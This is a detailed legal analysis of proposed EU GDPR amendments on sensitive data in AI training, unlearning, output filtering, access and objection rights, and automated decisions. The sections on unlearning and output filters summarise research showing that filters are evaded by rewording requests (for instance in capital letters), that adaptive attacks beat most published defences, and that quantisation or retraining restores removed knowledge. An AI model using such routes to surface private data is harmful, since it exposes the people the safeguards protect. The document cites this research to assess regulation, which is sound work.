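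The Court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within the limits of their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to examine a page when someone asks it to remove the link, and weigh that person's rights against the public's freedom of information.

Developers would like the same treatment. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne gave it to Meta, at least provisionally, in the 2025 case about Facebook and Instagram posts. For users' own public posts, the judges relied on the exception for data manifestly made public. For posts about other people, they reasoned that the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took a similar position in its June 2025 guidance on web scraping. It does not treat collecting sensitive data unintentionally, despite precautions,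 as unlawful in itself, but it expects developers to delete such data once they learn of it.

Like a search engine operator, an AI developer can't review the whole web in advance. But the remedy in *GC and Others* worked because people can search for their own names and see the results, and because Google can remove a link in seconds. Someone whose illness appears in a training set will usually never find out, and if she does, the developer may be unable to remove the information from the model. The Court also gave considerable weight to freedom of information because search engines help people find pages that others have published, whereas a chatbot's developer chooses its sources and keeps its own copies. The Court could extend the argument to AI, but it would have to explain why a right exercised on request is enough for people who have no way of knowing that they should make a request.

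### The proposed exception, step by step

Article 9(2)(k) would lift the ban for processing "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model, on the conditions set out in Article 9(5). These conditions form a procedure:

1. The developer takes technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in a dataset or in the model, it removes them.
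3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it protects the data without undue delay, so that the model does not use them to produce outputs and nobody discloses them or makes them available to third parties.

Recital 33, which gives the reasoning, echoes *GC and Others* when it refers to the controller's "capabilities" to identify and remove sensitive data. The proposal is stricter than that judgment because the developer has to act before anyone complains, which a search engine does not. It is also more lenient, because the developer may keep the data in the model even after a complaint, as long as the protection works.

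The exception does not cover sensitive data that a developer wants to use. A company building a diagnostic model needs health records for its purpose, so under the recital it must rely on one of the older exceptions, such as explicit consent. The AI Act has its own rules for using sensitive data to correct bias.

The Council's changes are easiest to see in the recital of the Council of the EU's draft of 21 May 2026:

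| | Commission | Council, May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Data that remain although the purpose does not require them | Only "incidental and residual" data that the controller did not initially plan to process |
| Users' prompts | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| When the data may stay | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes "manifestly disproportionate" effort |
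| Protection of what stays | Against use in outputs, disclosure and access by third parties | Also against further processing and use for other purposes |
| Proof | General duty of accountability | Documented assessment, with processes to monitor whether the measures work |

The exclusion of prompts may matter most. People tell chatbots about their depression, their pregnancies and their parents' dementia, so a provider that keeps these conversations to train its next model should expect them to contain sensitive data. Under the May draft, it could not rely on the new exception for this data and would need explicit consent or another existing exception. The user's consent would not always be enough, because many prompts concern other people.

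According to Cornelißen, the October mandate keeps the core of this version. Sensitive data may be present only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that finds any must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. His summary does not mention disproportionate effort as a reason not to delete the data. If the article also omitted it, a developer that could afford to retrain would have to, making the exception much stricter than in May.

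### What governments and others made of it

Latvia opposed the idea on principle. In comments on an earlier draft, which the Council of the EU circulated in March 2026, it raised the same objection about technological neutrality that applies to Article 88bis, and warned that the law could fragment. For example, a web archive may hold the same pages as a training set, including stray references to people's illnesses, but it could not use Article 9(2)(k). It would have to rely on *GC and Others* or on the rules for archiving.

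Denmark had the opposite complaint. Its comments appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a collection of member states' views on the May draft. No single change was a red line for Denmark, but with Articles 9(2)(k) and 9(5) amended and Article 88c gone, it found it hard to see any real simplification for AI. This is fair as far as paperwork is concerned, because the new duties to document and monitor cost money and would burden small developers more than large ones. But the May draft kept the main benefit for developers, which is that a stray sensitive item would no longer make the whole dataset unlawful.

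The EDPB and the EDPS seem to have taken a middle position in their joint opinion. A conference presentation, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, lists what appear to be their views, including a request to clarify the scope of the exception. The words "incidental and residual" clarify it somewhat, but they do not specify how much sensitive data can remain in a dataset before it stops being residual. This matters because even 0.1% of a very large scrape is millions of pages.

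AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, sees no need for any privilege and considers the current rules sufficient. That is true if courts extend the search-engine argument to AI. If they apply the Meta judgment strictly, the current rules forbid almost every large language model, including those that companies and public bodies already use. Barczentewicz, by contrast, recommended adopting the exception. Both positions depend on which approach the Court takes to AI, which it has not yet decided.

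ztfr.eu calls the Council's version noticeably better than the Commission's but points out that neither defines "disproportionate effort" or effective protection. What those terms can reasonably demand depends on what developers are technically able to do.

### Keeping sensitive data out

The easiest way for a developer to reduce sensitive data in a training set is to leave out sources where it is concentrated, such as patient forums, dating sites and the websites of religious communities. Some sensitive data will remain, because people also mention illnesses on sites about football or gardening.

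The developer needs a filter for those pages. Most available tools look for identifiers, such as names and addresses, and have no category for religion or sexual orientation. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (Kocaman, Santas, Gul and colleagues, 2025) tested four products on 48 clinical documents annotated by medical experts. The F1 score, which combines the share of identifiers found with the share of flagged items that were in fact identifiers, was 96 per cent for John Snow Labs, 91 for Microsoft's Azure, 83 for Amazon's service and 79 for GPT-4o. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, and newer general models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Clinical notes are also easier to filter than the open web, because the type of document is known in advance.

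Even a good filter misses many sensitive pages at the scale of a web scrape. In a hypothetical but plausible scrape of 10 billion pages, one in a thousand reveals something about an identifiable person's health, which makes 10 million sensitive pages. A filter that catches 95 per cent of them misses 500,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless pages, it removes about 100 million of them, and fewer than one in ten of the pages it removes is sensitive. The developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other or by using a slower, better filter.

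Audits suggest that this problem occurs in real datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) examined about 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and found hundreds of job applications, some of which disclosed a disability. The dataset's creators had used software to blur faces, but the audit estimated that it had missed about 102 million of them.

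A developer can remove a patient's identity from a page about an illness instead of deleting the whole page. This preserves more useful text, but the remaining details may still identify the person. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah, Li and colleagues tested tools that do this by giving an attacker a few facts about a person and measuring how much more the attacker could learn from the cleaned text. On a set of patient descriptions taken from medical exam questions, Azure's tool failed to protect 74 per cent of the information.

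Crude filters can also disproportionately remove text by or about minority groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) examined a dataset whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. The filter removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in white-aligned American English, and disproportionately removed text about gay and lesbian people. A filter designed to protect data about people's sexual orientation could have the same effect, leaving models with less information about the groups Article 9 exists to protect.

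Still, a great advantage of filtering before training is that its effects last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge later. A single topic such as biological weapons is easier to filter than scattered facts about private individuals. But the result supports the order of the steps in Article 9(5) and gives authorities a reason to be strict about the first one.

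### Removing data from a trained model

Developers must remove sensitive data when they "identify" them, which could give companies an incentive not to look. The Commission's requirement of effective measures throughout a system's life makes that strategy harder to pursue, and the Council's monitoring duty would make it harder still.

Testing a model once for personal data is also not enough. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked which personal details a model could reproduce at different points in its training. Some details that the model did not reproduce at first became extractable after it had seen similar ones, and in some settings these accounted for up to a third of the details found. Removing some people's details and retraining could also cause the model to memorise other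 people's. A developer that honours one person's removal request may therefore expose someone else's data, and would only notice by testing again.

The only certain way to delete a post from a model is to retrain the model without it. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 1.46 million GPU hours of training for the 8-billion-parameter version and 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter version. Retraining them would cost about $2.9 million and $62 million at $2 per GPU hour, the rate the Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its V3 model in 2024. Larger current models cost more. An authority is unlikely to demand retraining to remove a single post.

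Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining a model from scratch. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that it stops producing certain information, while also training it on other text so that it retains everything else. This often appears to work on the usual tests, because the model no longer answers questions about that information. Researchers have since examined whether the information is gone or only harder to reach.

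In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had a model unlearn a set of facts that were independent of one another, then retrained it on some of those facts and asked about the others. Since the facts used in retraining could not reveal the others, any correct answers had to come from information still in the weights. The retraining recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

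A second weakness can appear without an attacker, when a company compresses its model. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits, which is called quantisation, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. The models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. Unlearning changes the weights so slightly that rounding often undoes the change. A developer could thus remove a health disclosure from its model and then bring it back by releasing a compressed version for phones.

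Some newer methods look more durable. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues, describes training a partly randomised copy of an unlearned model to imitate that model's outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. The method is more reliable than earlier ones, but it saves too little money over retraining to help with one person's complaint.

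A developer can also design a model so that data can be removed later. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia, Farhat and colleagues trained separate modules on different owners' datasets and combined them, so that anyone running the model can exclude a dataset by switching off its module. This would suit a newspaper that withdraws its archive, but it cannot remove a single post from a module that everybody else needs.

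The recital's assumption that erasing data from a model will often take disproportionate effort is therefore realistic. The danger is that the exception to the duty to erase becomes the norm, and that protection of the data then depends almost entirely on the last step.

### Keeping data out of the answers

The simplest output filter looks for a name in the model's answer. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told TechCrunch that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, according to Coldewey's *Why does the name 'David Mayer' crash ChatGPT?* (2024). Such a block can be very thorough, but this one applied to everyone with that name.

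Filters that look for exact passages are easier to evade. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that stopped every word-for-word copy of the training data. Users could get around it by asking for the text in a slightly different style, for instance in capital letters. A paraphrased health disclosure reveals the illness just as well as the original wording.

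Classifiers trained to recognise meaning do better. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system meant to block instructions for chemical weapons against 10,000 artificially generated attacks. The system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. These results are good, but they come from a well-funded company working on one subject. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, though almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original tests.

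How much this matters depends on who is asking. Few people will spend days attacking a chatbot to learn about a private person's illness. A landlord or a curious colleague will type in the name and give up if nothing comes back. A filter that blocks the combination of a name and a health condition is probably enough to stop them, as long as the developer controls access to the model, but it may well not be enough to protect a celebrity's medical history.

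To block a name from appearing with an illness, the filter's developer has to store the two together, and a list of names and illnesses is more dangerous than the scraped forum it came from. The developer can reduce this risk by blocking all health statements about the listed people without recording which illness prompted each entry.

Filters do not help when a model's weights are public, and publishing a model that contains sensitive data arguably makes the data "available to third parties" anyway. The developer could then not rely on the third step of Article 9(5) and would have to remove the data or withdraw the model, though it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. Neither the Commission nor the Council addresses this problem in the recital, although it could make the exception nearly useless to open-weight developers once they find sensitive data.

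### A neighbour's post about an illness

Suppose Ilse Verhoeven rents an allotment in Ghent. In 2019 a neighbour wrote on a gardening forum, using Ilse's full name, that Ilse could not dig that spring because her MS was back. A developer later scraped the forum to train a chat model with 8 billion parameters, which it offers only through its own website. The developer had excluded health sites, but its filter missed the post because "MS" has several meanings. When Ilse asks the chatbot about her allotment association, the answer mentions her multiple sclerosis, and she complains.

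Under current law, the developer cannot argue that Ilse made the information public, because her neighbour did. On a strict reading of the Meta judgment, the developer has been breaking the law since it collected the post. If the search-engine argument applies, the developer's duty begins when she complains, and a court would have to decide whether blocking the answer is equivalent to removing a link.

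The Commission's exception would cover the developer's past use of the post, provided that the developer's filtering was good enough. The developer would now have to delete the post from its dataset and, if possible, from the model. Retraining would cost about 2.9 million dollars, so the developer could argue that this was a disproportionate effort and block the answer instead. Under the Council's May draft, it would do the same, but it would also have to record why it was not retraining and keep checking that the block worked, including after any compression of the model.

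The answer is less clear if Ilse's complaint prompts an audit that turns up 40,000 similar posts. Retraining the model to remove one post would be absurd, but retraining it to remove all of them costs about 73 dollars per post, which many people would consider a modest price for removing information about someone's illness from a commercial product. The texts do not say whether a developer should assess the effort for each post or for all of them together. If the developer can always assess posts one at a time, removal will always be disproportionate, however many people the model exposes.

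Developers replace their models regularly, and leaving Ilse's post out of the next model's training data takes almost no effort. A sensible authority would therefore accept a block for now and insist that the next model be trained without the post. It would help if the final text required this expressly, because a developer that builds the new model on top of the old one could otherwise carry the disclosure forward indefinitely.

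If Ilse had written the post herself, under her own name on an open forum, the existing exception for data manifestly made public would probably apply, and the question would again be whether the developer could rely on legitimate interest. If a garden centre had licensed the model for its own website, it would be operating an AI system that contains her health data. The new exception would cover it too, but because the garden centre could not remove anything from the weights, it could only filter its own chatbot's answers and press the developer to act.

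### Biometric checks under the user's sole control

Article 9(2)(l) is a separate, narrower exception for biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, that a company uses to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The recital in the Council's May draft distinguishes this verification from identification, which the exception does not cover. Verification compares one face with one stored template, as a phone does when it unlocks, while identification searches a database for a match.

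The check must be necessary, and the biometric data or the means of using them must be under the person's sole control. In the May draft, sole control means that the company is technically unable to read the data in decrypted form. Either the template stays on the person's device, or the company stores it encrypted and only the person holds the key. The EDPB accepted the same two arrangements for facial recognition at airports in its Opinion 11/2024.

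The Council added that companies should prefer methods without biometrics where possible and choose the least intrusive of equally effective methods. Denmark counted these additions among the changes that left little simplification, while the presentation that appears to summarise the joint opinion lists biometric verification among the supported proposals. The exception offers little to AI developers, because a company that cannot decrypt its customers' face templates cannot use them to train a facial recognition model.

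## What people are told and what they can demand

Most people whose data are in a training set will never see that data in a chatbot's answer, so they depend on the GDPR's rights to information, access and objection to find out what a company holds about them and stop it from using the data. The GDPR also protects them from certain fully automated decisions. The Commission proposed to strengthen the right to object and loosen the other three protections. The governments softened some of the proposed cuts but also dropped the stronger right to object.

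### Information when a company collects data

Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses their data, who receives the data, how long it keeps the data and what rights people have. Article 13 covers data the company collects from the person, for instance through a sign-up form, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere, for instance by web scraping. The proposed amendments do not change Article 14. The new exemption is in Article 13, so it matters only to companies that collect data directly from people.

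The Commission would exempt a company from having to inform a person about its use of their data if its activity is not "data-intensive", its relationship with the person is clear and circumscribed, and it has reasonable grounds to assume that the person already knows who it is and why it uses the data. The company would lose the exemption if it passed the data to others, sent it outside the EU, made automated decisions or created a high risk for people.

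The governments narrowed this exemption in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, four months before the October agreement. Its Article 13 also excludes complex processing, large amounts of data, sensitive data and criminal records. The recital gives a craftsman's clients and the members of a sports club as typical cases for the exemption, and rules out employers, public authorities and private bodies that perform a task in the public interest. The Commission had already named employment as too complex, so the main addition is the public sector. Because these limits are only in a recital, a local authority could still argue that a simple membership list meets every condition in the article.

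Few users of AI would benefit from the exemption. A plumber who keeps her customers' addresses in a notebook would no longer need a privacy notice. But if she pastes their emails into an online chatbot to draft quotes, she would lose the exemption under either text. She would be passing data to the chatbot's provider, and the GDPR's definition of a recipient is broad enough to include a company that works on her behalf.

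The two versions differ when a company wants to use data it already holds for a new purpose. Today it must tell its customers before it does so, for example before it trains a model on their messages. The Commission's exemption would cover this notice as well as the one given when the data is collected, while the Council's June draft appears to cover only the notice at collection. The difference will rarely matter for large training runs, which are data-intensive under any reading, but it could matter for a small firm that adapts an existing model to a few hundred customer emails.

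### Access requests and the optician's newsletter

Even people who receive no notice can use Article 15 to find out whether a company holds data about them and obtain a copy, along with details such as the source of the data. The company normally has a month to answer and may not charge for the first copy. People do not have to give a reason for the request. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a dentist had to provide a free copy of a patient's records even though the patient wanted them for a possible malpractice claim (C-307/22).

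Article 12(5) lets a company refuse a request, or charge a fee for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. In *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), the Court of Justice considered whether a first request could be excessive. Someone living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Germany and asked for access to his data thirteen days later (CJEU press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, 2026). The optician refused, arguing that the request was part of a broader pattern (datenschutz notizen, *When access requests become abusive*).

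On 19 March 2026, the Court held that a company may refuse even a person's first data subject access request (DSAR) if its only purpose is to claim compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The decision depends mainly on the person's intent, which the company has to prove, as HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* explains. The time between signing up and asking for access is relevant evidence. So are media reports and blog posts about a person's habit of making requests and then claiming damages, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU*, which still describes the burden of proof as high. A company that wrongly refuses a request may have to pay damages, because the Court held in the same judgment that violating the right of access can itself justify them, as E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* points out.

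The ruling came four months after the Commission's proposal and removed much of the reason for amending Article 12(5), since companies can now refuse the most clearly abusive requests under the existing text. The proposal goes further in two ways. It would let a company refuse access if the person "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and the company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. The Commission reasons that a company cannot know what the requester intends and can prove abuse only to a limited extent.

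The phrase about other purposes can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the person must abuse the right, and the other purpose only describes that abuse. On the wider reading, using the right for another purpose is itself abuse, and the patient in the 2023 case would have had to pay for the records or do without them. The Commission's examples, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, favour the narrow reading. But a company that wants to refuse a request will use the wider one, and the person will have to complain or sue to get an answer.

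In its June draft, the Council of the EU replaced the phrase with "an abusive intention". The company would have to demonstrate this intention in light of all the circumstances and give reasons for a refusal. This is close to *Brillen Rottler* and seems to drop the Commission's lower standard of proof. But the Council's version is wider than the Commission's in that it covers requests under all the rights, including requests to correct or delete data, and lets data protection authorities reject complaints on the same ground. Cornelißen reports that the October mandate makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, and that the Council's press release leaves open how much easier.

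The right of access works best against an AI company when the person asking is one of its users. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year can ask for all her conversations and anything the provider has inferred from them. Someone who suspects that a developer scraped her posts is in a weaker position. The developer may reply that it cannot tell which of its billions of pages concern her, and the GDPR does not require it to collect more data just to find out. She can help by supplying her nickname or the addresses of the pages. The Commission's recital would weaken her position further, because it says requests should be as specific as possible and treats "overly broad and undifferentiated" ones as excessive. She may only be able to make a broad request, since nobody outside the company knows what is in the training set.

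### How Uber drivers used access requests

Workers often request their data to find out why their pay fell or why an app stopped sending them work, rather than to protect their privacy. Algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3 per cent of EU workers in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, according to *Worker Data Rights* (2025), a report by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

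The best-known cases concern ride-hailing. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts how six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. A lower court had in 2021 rejected Uber's argument that its drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for other purposes. The Commission's wording would give that argument a basis in the text of the GDPR.

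Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined this risk in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki reported in November 2026. They considered how four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including those against Uber and Ola, might have gone under the proposed amendments. They concluded that employers would have more grounds to refuse access. Workers might have to make their requests more specific, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information the employer already has. Ponce Del Castillo warned that workers whose employers monitor them illegally may have no way to prove it.

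The study applies the new wording to the facts of old cases, so it cannot show how courts would decide. Four successful cases also reveal little about the many requests that never reach a court. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because an employer can refuse a request at little expense and a driver would need an expensive lawsuit to challenge the refusal. The conclusion is strongest for the Commission's text. Under the Council's June draft, Uber would have to prove that its drivers acted with abusive intention, and wanting to understand their pay is unlikely to qualify.

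An example in the draft's recital could cause trouble for workers. It treats a request as abusive if the person intends "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". The example may be aimed at litigants who overwhelm their opponents with paperwork, but an employer in a dismissal case could argue that a request for evidence has the same aim. Adding a sentence stating that gathering evidence for a genuine claim is not abuse would settle the matter.

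The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* recommends moving in the other direction by making Article 80 fully mandatory. That article allows organisations to enforce people's rights on their behalf, but each member state decides whether they can do so without being asked. Collective action would also help people whose data is used to train AI, since few people will go to court over one forum post.

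### Objecting before and after training

People can use the right of access to find out what data a company has about them, and they can object to make it stop using that data. Under Article 21, they can object, for reasons relating to their particular situation, to processing based on legitimate interest or on a task in the public interest. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. While the company considers the objection, the person can require it to restrict the processing, which should keep disputed posts out of a training run that starts in the meantime.

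Under the Commission's Article 88c, a company could neither ask people why they objected to the use of their data for AI nor refuse the objection. The Council's Article 88bis keeps the ordinary right to object, which noyb describes as an opt-out "in specific cases". Cornelißen reads the article as extending that right to every legal basis, but even then the company could ask for reasons and give its own grounds for refusing.

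A developer should find it hard to show compelling grounds for refusing an objection made before training. Developers argue that the effect on each person is slight because that person's posts make almost no difference to a model. For the same reason, they can hardly need any particular person's posts. A hospital that trains a model on 300 cases of a rare disease has a better argument, because losing any one patient's data makes the model noticeably worse.

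The developer has a stronger case against an objection once the model has been trained. The developer can still delete the person's posts from its dataset, but it may claim that the cost of retraining is a compelling ground for keeping the model as it is. The Commission's version formally rules out this defence, but an objection made after training still mostly protects against use of the data in the next model. LinkedIn, which began training on European members' data in November 2025, tells members that switching off the training setting does not affect training that has already happened.

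The large platforms' opt-outs already go beyond what Article 21 requires in some respects. In 2024, Meta's objection form required users to explain how the training affected them. By 2025, Meta accepted objections without reasons, which helped it in the balancing test. An unconditional right to object would make more difference against companies that have no relationship with the people whose data they use and see less advantage in offering more than the law requires.

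How a company presents the choice also matters. In 2024, the social network X used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok by default, and many users discovered the opt-out setting only after training had begun. They had the right to object throughout, but those who learned of it too late depended on a regulator to protect them. The Irish data protection authority went to court, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between early May and 1 August.

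People who never used a service are the hardest to reach. A developer that scrapes the web usually informs them through a notice on its own website, which they can read only if they know the developer exists. They must then work out which of their data the developer might have. OpenAI's removal form in 2023 asked people to list prompts that made the model mention them, which nobody can do before the model is available. People also have to repeat the process for every developer, including those that later buy or download the same dataset. Each developer needs enough information to tell their posts from those of someone with the same name, so they may have to provide more personal data to limit how much is used.

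An unconditional right to object solves none of these problems. A waiting period between collection and training, with public notice of the sources, would give people a realistic chance to object. A single register that all developers had to check would do the same, but a list of everyone who wants to keep their data out of AI would need careful protection.

### Decisions made by a machine

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand that a human step in, and they can give their own view and contest the result.

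The leading case is *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from the agency, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

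The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid responsibility, the agency because it did not refuse the loan and the lender because it did not calculate the score. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it first. The judgment extends well beyond credit. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants may be taking decisions under Article 22 if employers nearly always follow the ranking.

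After *SCHUFA*, companies need the exceptions more often, and the Commission proposed to widen the contract exception. At present, a company has trouble showing that automation is necessary if people could make the decision just as effectively, although the regulators' guidance allows for cases where the number of applications makes human decisions impractical. Under the Commission's text, the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

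Today, a company has to justify leaving the decision to a machine. Under the new wording, it could be enough that the contract requires a decision of some kind, and almost every important contract does. For example, a bank must decide whether to lend, and a landlord must decide which tenant to accept. The word "necessary" would then exclude little more than decisions unrelated to the contract.

The Commission's proposal also replaces the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them only in the listed cases. This changes less than it seems to, because the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

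The Council's first compromise draft, of February 2026, removed the amendment, which EDRi welcomed. The June draft brings it back, restoring the wording about a right but keeping the Commission's extension of the contract exception. Under a recital that the Commission proposed and the Council retained, a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. That may favour a model that uses ten facts about an applicant over one that uses a thousand, but it does not require the company to consider having a human make the decision.

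The trade-union study applied the change to another Uber case, in which four drivers had lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. According to Turki, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement for three of the drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The study argues that, under the change, Uber could claim that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

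Uber would have a stronger defence for the initial decision, but it would still have to offer a real human review to drivers who asked for one, so a reviewer without authority would remain a problem. A 2024 EU directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, also gives platform workers more specific protection by requiring a human to take any decision to suspend or close their accounts.

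### A refused loan

Suppose Daniela applies on a bank's website for a 9,000-euro loan to buy a used car. The bank's model combines her income with a credit agency's score and rejects her application within seconds. Daniela does not know that the agency has confused her with someone with the same name who left a phone bill unpaid.

The bank must tell Daniela that it decides automatically and roughly how. The new exemption from Article 13 does not apply under either text, because both exclude automated decisions from it. She can also ask the bank and the agency for her data and an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain which data it used and how, in a form the person can understand. A formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the bank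 tells Daniela that she would have received the loan if not for the unpaid bill, she can spot the mistake and have the agency correct it.

An objection is less useful to Daniela, because it only stops the processing, and a bank that cannot assess her will not lend to her. The agency probably relies on legitimate interest, so she can object to its scoring today. If the bank relies on the steps needed for a contract, she cannot object to its processing under Article 21, although she might be able to under Article 88bis if Cornelißen's reading is correct.

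| | Law today | Commission | Council, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the bank refuse her request for data and an explanation? | Only if it proves the request is unfounded or excessive | Also if she abuses the right for purposes unrelated to data protection, on a lower standard of proof | Also if it demonstrates abusive intention |
| May a machine alone refuse the loan? | Only if automation is necessary for the contract, or another exception applies | Yes, if the decision is necessary for the contract, even if a clerk could take it | As in the Commission's text |
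| Can she demand a human review? | Yes, under the contract exception | Yes | Yes |

The change to Article 22 therefore affects when a human looks at her case. A bank that refuses 30,000 applications a year and needs 20 minutes to check each one properly would need 10,000 hours to check every refusal before sending it. If it reviews cases only on request and one refused applicant in twenty asks, it would need 500 hours. Some of the saving may reach customers through faster answers or cheaper loans. But no human would consider the other 28,500 applications, and errors like the one in Daniela's file would remain undiscovered unless the applicant suspected something.

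Borrowers have an additional protection that the omnibus does not change. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new consumer credit rules have entitled them to an explanation and a human review whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if a clerk signs the refusal. People refused a flat or a mobile phone contract by an automated system will usually have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

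## Re-using data for research and through the merged Data Act

The bank that refused Daniela a loan also holds years of old applications, which would make good training data for its next model. It collected them to decide on loans, so it must check whether training is compatible with that purpose. The Data Omnibus would make such re-use easier by defining scientific research, which gets special treatment under the GDPR, and by merging three data-sharing laws into the Data Act.

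### What counts as scientific research

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR already favours re-use for scientific research, but the regulation's articles do not define "scientific research". Under Recital 159, the term should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded research.

The Commission would add a definition as Article 4(38), which Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, quotes in full. It covers "any research which can also support innovation", including technological development and demonstration. The research must meet three conditions:

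- It contributes to scientific knowledge or applies existing knowledge "in novel ways".
- It aims to contribute to "the growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing".
- It follows the ethical standards of its field.

A final sentence adds that the research may also pursue a commercial interest.

Anyone who meets the definition would benefit as follows:

| | Law today | Commission text |
|---|---|---|
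| Re-use for research | Not incompatible with the original purpose, given safeguards | Compatible, with no case-by-case test |
| Legitimate interest | Available if the controller passes the three-step test | A recital confirms that lawful research pursues a legitimate interest; necessity and balancing remain |
| Telling people who supplied the data themselves | Required before the new use | Not required if impossible or disproportionate; public notice instead |
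| Sensitive data | Needs an exception under Article 9 | The same |

William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes compatibility as automatic under the proposal. This matters most to companies that already hold data, such as banks, hospitals and social networks. A developer that scrapes the web for training gains little, because it collected the data for that purpose.

Recital 37 of the European Commission's proposal limits the information exemption by requiring the controller to make reasonable efforts to obtain contact details if they are readily available. A bank would therefore have to inform its current customers, because it can email them, but it could use a public notice for people who closed their accounts years ago and whose addresses no longer work. Article 14 already provides a similar exemption for companies that don't collect data directly from the people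 concerned.

### Would a company training a commercial model qualify?

Suppose the bank wants to train a credit model on the old applications and license the model to other lenders. The definition begins with "any research", so it leaves open what counts as research. Recital 28 helps a little by referring to a methodical and systematic approach. Comparing several new training methods on the same data would fit that description. Applying an established method to the bank's own files looks more like product development, even if the engineers work carefully.

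The word "or" makes the condition about knowledge easy to meet. The bank doesn't have to discover anything if it applies a known technique in a new way, and nearly every new product does that to some extent.

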